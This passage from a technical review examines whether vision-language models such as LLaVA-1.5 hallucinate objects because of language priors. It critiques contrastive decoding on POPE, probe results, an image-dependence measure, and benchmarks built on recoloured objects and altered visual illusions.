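Weakening the visual evidence with random noise roughly doubled the misses and slightly reduced the hallucinations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model filled every gap with plausible objects. But random noise may be a poor imitation of how CLIP loses visual information. Noise can hide the whole scene, while an encoder that records the kitchen but omits the chairs would leave the language model's expectation of chairs intact.

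Yin and colleagues tested whether VCD's gains on POPE reflect better use of the image by comparing VCD with sham corrections. In the COCO random setting, VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% under greedy decoding to 88.6%. A sham correction that changed all close decisions to "yes" raised it to 89.6%, because LLaVA-1.5 answers "no" too often on these questions. In the adversarial setting, VCD lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 81.9%.

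*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined how contrastive decoding corrects the model's scores on each question. Before correction, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" for 257 of 4,500 absent objects and 3,453 of 4,500 present ones. A correction that targets hallucinations should lower the "yes" score for those 257 absent objects, but VCD raised it for 96.5% of them. Adding the same constant to the "yes" score on every question gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% to 85.89% for the three contrastive methods. Accuracy on POPE can therefore rise without any change in how much the model relies on its expectations rather than on a particular image.

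To check their method, Bendre and colleagues also trained a probe on vectors inside the language model to detect whether the object in the question was present. Among the questions LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to, the probe scored an object that was present higher than a hallucinated one about 89% of the time. This is one of the few probe results on absent objects. It suggests that the model's vectors often contain some evidence against an object it hallucinates, which is consistent with the VELens estimates for attribute errors.

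The probe's results warrant caution for two reasons. LLaVA-1.5 may be less confident when it hallucinates, and the probe may partly detect that lack of confidence. POPE's questions also cover the same present objects in all three settings, so the probe's training data may have included copies of its test questions.

### Expectations that build up in a description

Free descriptions are a better test for language priors than POPE, because the words the model has already written can lead it to expect other things in the scene.

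Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measured how much a description depends on the image by running a model with its image features and again with those features set to zero. For each word $w$ they computed

$$\Delta(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{image, text}) - \log P(w \mid \text{text})$$

In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of COCO images, $\Delta$ averaged 0.39 in the first half and 0.07 in the second, so the image made the words about 1.5 times as likely in the first half but only 1.07 times as likely in the second. Ren and colleagues found that the divergence similarly fell from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth.

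A word with a low $\Delta$ can still be correct. If the model has correctly written "a red double-decker", it hardly needs the image to predict "bus". Across 50 images, 1.60% of the words in the lowest tenth by $\Delta$ were hallucinated, compared with 0.43% in the second-highest tenth. But a hallucinated word had a lower $\Delta$ than a correct one only 58.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Zhao and colleagues describe $\Delta$ as a diagnostic heuristic and do not claim that it identifies causes.

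They also built a decoding method, SAFE, that penalises words with a low $\Delta$. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open-ended questions, 44% of SAFE's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 74% to 83% for the other methods. They warn that this result depends on a single GPT-based judge, which may favour SAFE's cautious answers. On COCO descriptions, SAFE was barely better than ordinary beam search after an adjustment for length.

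Hallucination also depends on how the software picks words from the model's predictions. Bendre and colleagues found that 57.4% of LLaVA-1.5's sampled descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 50.0% under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share fell from 31.2% to 22.8%. Some hallucinations therefore come from randomly choosing a word other than the model's most likely one. No contrastive method did as well as greedy decoding on either model.

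### Images that contradict the expected answer

A more direct test keeps the expected answer the same and changes the picture. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models everyday objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour the object in the picture was, the models were right at least 86% of the time, and recolouring lowered their accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points. They did worse when asked what colour the object usually is, which required ignoring the image. On that question they were right only 18% to 56% of the time.

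Lietzow and colleagues investigated how the models recall the usual colour by switching off 2.5% to 4.8% of the models' attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers about usual colours to the visible colour, but it changed at most 7.5% of the answers about visible colours. These models therefore follow the image by default and need extra processing to recall prior knowledge.

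This fits the odds account, because an image gives strong evidence of a single large object's colour. Jing and colleagues' test with text lists also fits, since the language model hardly ever reported an object missing from a plain list. Expectations should matter more when the object is small, partly hidden or in the background.

Visual illusions test a more difficult judgement. In a classic example, two circles of the same size look different because of the circles around them. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered such pictures so that the well-known answer became wrong, and made control versions without the misleading pattern. A model had to answer both a question and its opposite correctly, such as whether the circles are the same size and whether they are different sizes.

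| Both questions right (%) | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-5 often detected the change in the controls but almost never in the illusions, which suggests it recalled the famous answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on the altered pictures even without the misleading pattern, so recall can't be its main problem. Sun and colleagues conclude that the same wrong answer has different causes in different models.

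They also told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On illusions of size, its accuracy rose by 64 points for altered pictures but fell by 84 points for the originals. They take the rise as a sign that GPT-5 can see the change. A model that switched its usual answer from "same" to "different" would also produce this pattern, so the instruction may have replaced one bias with another.

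*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) argues more strongly that models take in the visual evidence but suppress it. It sampled eight answers to each question about pictures that contradict common sense, and counted a success if at least one was right. For three models, the success rate was 15 to 22 points higher with eight answers than with one. But this increase doesn't show that the models took in the evidence, because guessing also benefits from repeated tries. A model that guessed without visual evidence and was right 10% of the time would get at least one of eight answers right 57% of the time.

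*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models on pairs of original and altered images, with some questions about whether an object was present. Tools that supplied visual evidence helped in some settings, but the models still didn't reliably follow that evidence when it conflicted with their expectations.

To measure how much CLIP contributes to hallucination, a study would have to vary both the vision encoder and how strongly the language model expects an object. It could use photographs of kitchens and car parks, each with and without a chair, and test models that differ only in their vision encoder. If weak visual features and strong expectations combine as in the fork example, a better encoder should prevent more hallucinated chairs in the kitchens than in the car parks, where the expectation of a chair is weak.
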